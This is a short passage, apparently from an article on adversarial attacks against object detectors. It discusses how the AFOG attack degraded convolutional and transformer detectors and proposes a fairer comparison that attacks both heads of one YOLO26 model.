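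AFOG's results can't settle the question. The attack also reduced three older convolutional detectors to an mAP below 3%, but Yahn and colleagues tested those detectors on PASCAL VOC and the transformers on COCO, and the networks differ in many other ways. YOLO26 would allow a fairer test because one trained model can run with either head. Researchers could attack each head with the same budget and compare how many objects disappear and how many phantom boxes reach the output.
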